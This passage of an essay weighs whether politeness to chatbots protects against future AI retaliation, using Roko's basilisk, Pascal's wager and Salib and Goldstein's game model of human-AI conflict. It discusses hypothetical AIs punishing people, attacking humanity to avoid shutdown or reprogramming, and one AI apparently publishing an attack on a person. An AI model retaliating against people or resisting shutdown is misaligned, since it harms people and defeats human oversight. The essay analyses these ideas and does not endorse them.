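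A closer parallel is Roko's basilisk, which Roko Mijic posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2010. Mijic imagined a future superintelligent AI, otherwise benevolent, that would punish people who knew it might exist but didn't help create it. People who expected the punishment might work harder to build the AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's co-founder, deleted the post and banned the topic for five years, which made it famous. He also rejected the argument, because once the AI exists, it gains nothing by carrying out the threat.

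That objection also applies to an AI that only pursues its goals, since punishing someone for an insult from 2026 would use up resources without undoing the insult. It doesn't apply to a vengeful AI, which would punish people even if it gained nothing. The basilisk punishes people for not helping to build it rather than for rudeness, so helping to fund AI development through a paid subscription would probably placate it more than saying "thank you" would.

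### What two seconds have to buy

Suppose a user spends two extra seconds on courtesy in each of ten prompts a day. That is 7,300 seconds a year, or about two hours. Suppose also that a vengeful AI would take 40 years of the user's life, or about 351,000 hours. Ignoring any effect on the quality of the answers, which experiments found to be inconsistent, a year of courtesy is worth the time if:

reduction in the chance of punishment × hours the punishment takes > hours spent on courtesy

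Courtesy breaks even if it lowers the chance of punishment by 2.03 ÷ 350,640, or about 6 in a million. The invented probabilities used earlier to illustrate the four conditions gave a total of 0.45 percent, more than 700 times as high. Someone who believed those numbers, and that courtesy would remove the whole risk, would clearly be right to say "please".

A milder punishment makes courtesy harder to justify.

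| What the punishment takes | Hours | Reduction needed from a year of courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years of life | 350,640 | 6 in a million |
| One year | 8,766 | 230 in a million |
| One week | 168 | 12,000 in a million |

The harm from the blog post attacking Shambaugh was closer to a bad week than to a lost lifetime. A year of courtesy would have to lower the risk of something like that by 1.2 percentage points to be worthwhile as protection.

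Courtesy can reduce only the part of the risk that depends on manners. Its value as insurance depends on the difference between the chance that an AI harms a user for being rude and the chance that it harms the same user for being polite. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a million possible futures.

| Future AI | Number of futures | Harms a rude user in | Harms a polite user in |
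|---|---|---|---|
| Harms everyone | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Punishes rudeness | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Punishes courtesy | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Does none of these | 989,989 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,008 | 10,003 |

The rude user has about a 1 percent chance of being harmed, and courtesy lowers it by only 5 in a million, slightly less than the 6 in a million needed to break even. Courtesy would be worth it if 10 futures, rather than 8, contained an AI that punishes rudeness. The 10,000 futures with an AI that harms everyone don't affect the decision, although they are probably what most people picture when they imagine an AI uprising.

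An AI that punishes insults is easier to imagine than one that punishes requests made without a "please." If manners offer any protection, most of it would therefore come from not abusing chatbots, which takes no extra time.

### An AI that dislikes flattery

The third row of the table reflects the best-known objection to Pascal's wager. Other gods might exist, with other demands, and the same reasoning would support belief in each of them. The French philosopher Denis Diderot wrote in 1746 that "an Imam could reason just as well this way". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* credits the philosopher Michael Martin with the suggestion that one of these gods might punish the people who bet on him. Likewise, a future AI might despise flattery, reward candor, or resent people who wasted electricity on pleasantries.

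The best reply to this objection is that an AI that punishes rudeness seems more likely than one that punishes courtesy. Defenders of Pascal similarly argue that some gods are more probable than others, and the argument is stronger for AI because there is evidence about how models form their character. They learn from human writing, in which people resent insults far more often than thanks. In the July 2026 abuse experiment, several models objected to the user's hostile tone. The objection therefore reduces the benefit of courtesy but probably doesn't make courtesy harmful.

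Courtesy from fear may also fail as insurance because it is insincere. The philosopher William James suggested that God might not reward people who believe out of self-interest. An AI that could find a user's old chats might also find a post in which the user joked about being polite only because of the robot uprising. The post could be easier to find, since it is public and the chats are private.

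Pascal's answer to the sincerity problem was to advise people who couldn't believe to act as if they did, by taking holy water and having masses said, until belief came. A nervous user who says "please" for long enough may come to say it out of habit. People also rarely punish each other for perfunctory manners. A waiter usually prefers an automatic "thank you" to an insult, and an AI that learned from human behavior might well have the same preference.

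### Acting on very small chances

A more general objection is that people who act on every tiny chance of a huge loss are easy to exploit. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger with no weapon demands a wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. The stranger can always name a bigger reward, however unlikely the victim thinks the promise is. In the same way, anyone can invent an AI that punishes people for not thanking their satnav or toaster. If people spent 20 seconds a day on each invented danger, 2,880 of them would take up all 16 waking hours.

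Ignoring all small chances would be a mistake too, as *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* argues. The risk of dying on a short drive is well under one in a million, but wearing a seat belt is still sensible. By that standard, a chance of 6 in a million is not especially small.

But people estimate the risk of a short drive by counting real accidents, whereas nobody can tell whether courtesy lowers the risk of AI punishment by 6 in a million or 6 in a billion. A reduction of 6 in a million would just justify the time courtesy takes, while 6 in a billion would justify only a thousandth of it. Philosophy Now's *Pascals Artificial Intelligence Wager* suggests considering only risks that pass some threshold of plausibility. AI disaster in general may pass it, but an AI that searches old chats for missing pleasantries is a much more specific prediction. Someone who is polite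 and turns out to be wrong about the benefit would waste only two hours a year. Courtesy is therefore a harmless precaution, but the calculation can't show that skipping it is foolish.

### An AI that doesn't sort people by manners

A hostile AI might have good reasons not to single out rude people. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein analyze conflict between humans and AIs as a game. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine AIs that are at least as capable as people and have goals that people don't share. The law treats these AIs as property, so their owners can shut them down or reprogram them. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone, with these payoffs:

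| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by keeping the peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their exact values, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game.

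An attack in this game is all-out. An AI that killed only one chief executive for trying to shut it down would face reprisals from many other people, so it would do better to disable humanity permanently. A campaign against rude users would likewise alarm everyone else and leave them able to fight back.

An AI might still single people out in two cases. In the first, it has already defeated humanity, so it has no reprisals to fear and has time to search old chat logs. It would also have to spare many of the survivors and still care who had been polite. In the second, a weaker AI with no plan to take over goes after one person, as MJ Rathbun did. This is much more plausible, but the harm would probably be smaller, and the person's offense may have nothing to do with manners.

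### Fair treatment by law

Salib and Goldstein think that treating AIs better could make people safer, but only in particular ways. They first consider basic protections, such as a right not to be needlessly deleted. In one version of their game, AIs with these protections get a payoff of 1,500 for obeying humans who exploit them, compared with 1,000 for fighting. The humans get 3,500, compared with 3,000 for leaving the AIs alone, so both sides keep the peace.

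This peace is fragile. The 1,500 and 3,500 are shares of the 5,000 that humans would gain from a one-sided attack. If that figure were 3,999, humans couldn't give the AIs more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000, so the deal would fail. The AIs might also doubt that humans would honor the protections for long. Greater kindness could even make conflict more likely in this version, because if humans stopped exploiting the AIs, the AIs could gain 5,000 by attacking.

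Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as companies can. Both sides would gain if, for example, people traded computing power for a cancer cure. After enough such deals, the expected value of future trade would exceed what either side could win by fighting. This works only while people have something to offer that AIs want, which Salib and Goldstein think could last a long time but can't guarantee.

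Saying "thank you" to an AI doesn't help it pursue its goals or stop its owner from deleting it. Salib and Goldstein also consider whether informal norms could replace law. They cite the legal scholar Robert Ellickson's argument that neighbors in close-knit communities can settle disputes without law because they deal with each other repeatedly and care about their reputations. But they think an economy full of advanced AIs would need formal rules because it would be huge and impersonal. If those rules prevented a war, they would protect people regardless of how polite they had been to AIs.

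### Reasons for courtesy that don't depend on fear

Pascal finished by claiming that belief isn't a gamble, because believers gain in this life anyway by becoming humble, grateful and generous. Similarly, if courtesy to chatbots has benefits of its own, people have a reason to be polite even if no future AI ever finds out.

Courtesy might also benefit the AI itself. Arnet thinks that current chatbots aren't conscious and can't suffer, but Anthropic's Kyle Fish estimates a 15 percent chance that they are conscious. This reason for courtesy requires only a chance that the treatment matters to the AI now, not that an AI will remember it and take revenge later. It is a stronger reason to avoid cruelty than to say "please". Salib and Goldstein stress that even if an AI has interests, it is hard to know what would be good or bad for it. A separate "thank you" message makes the model run again to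 produce a reply, and nobody knows whether a conscious model would welcome that.

Courtesy to chatbots might also benefit other people, if the way someone talks to machines affects how they treat humans. In the most direct test, *How Human is AI?* (2026), Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges told US workers with supervisory duties to praise ChatGPT, blame it, get angry with it or stay neutral while they worked on two tasks with it. The participants then wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten to test a product. Two raters who didn't know which instructions the writers had received scored 151 emails for hostility on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 2.08 for people who had blamed ChatGPT and 1.21 for people who had praised it.

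That is a substantial gap, but the reported comparison is between blame and praise, not blame and a neutral tone. Blaming ChatGPT may have made people harsher to Jamie, or praising it may have made them kinder. Participants also wrote the emails in the same session, after following instructions to express a particular emotion, so some may have stayed in that role.

Other experiments suggest that working with a machine can affect how people treat each other, even if they are polite to it. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 1,261 people each spent two and a half minutes writing a funny caption with a partner. The partner was always GPT-4, but half the participants thought it was a person called Alex. Everyone then rated a caption supposedly written by another participant. Those who knew they had worked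 with an AI gave lower ratings. The effect was small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had knowingly worked with an AI would be the harsher judge about 57 percent of the time.

The two groups didn't differ significantly in how polite they were to their partner, but people were more demanding with the AI and treated it more as a means to an end. Starting an order with "please" wouldn't necessarily change that.

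*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports a similar result from two experiments with 4,171 people. Participants played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a partner they believed was a bot or a human, then played with a new human partner. In the first experiment, the odds of cooperating with the new partner were about half as high for people who had played with a supposed bot. People also cooperated more with the new partner if the first partner had copied their moves than if it had moved at random, whether they thought the first partner was a bot or a human. This supports the idea that habits spread from machines to people, but the game involved no conversation, so it doesn't show that courteous words matter.

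Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*. They conclude that these effects exist in the short term, but that how long they last and how large they are in ordinary life remain unclear. They suggest changing the chatbots, for example by having them respond to demeaning messages with calm assertiveness instead of silent compliance. That could help people who would never choose to be polite to a machine, but it is also untested.

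### The case against saying "please"

Elgan, a technology journalist, thinks courtesy teaches the wrong lesson. In 2018 he argued against making children say "please" and "thank you" to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. He feared it might create "a lifelong intuition in children that software has feelings that can be hurt", or even teach them that software is an authority to obey. In December 2026 he repeated the advice for adults, citing the astrophysicist Adam Frank, who recommends telling a chatbot to call itself "the system" instead of "I" and never thanking it. Elgan worries that people who see a mind in software may develop delusions or come to depend on it, and give up real relationships for it.

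Elgan offers no evidence that saying "please" causes those harms, though they are serious and Arnet shares some of the concern. The 2025 Ipsos poll suggests that most adults can be polite to AI without believing it has feelings. In the poll, 67 percent of British adults were polite to AI, and 13 percent agreed that it can feel emotion. Even if all of the 13 percent were polite, about four in five polite adults didn't share the belief.

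The poll doesn't address his point about children, who are still learning what has a mind. Gu and colleagues have nearly the opposite concern, that children who can order an obliging machine around may get less practice at politeness and taking turns. A parent could respond to both concerns by asking for good manners and explaining that Alexa is a program.

Elgan's objection is stronger against precautionary politeness than against ordinary manners. Someone can say "please" from habit without believing anything about the software, but a person who says it to avoid future retaliation is each time treating the software as an authority whose anger they should fear.
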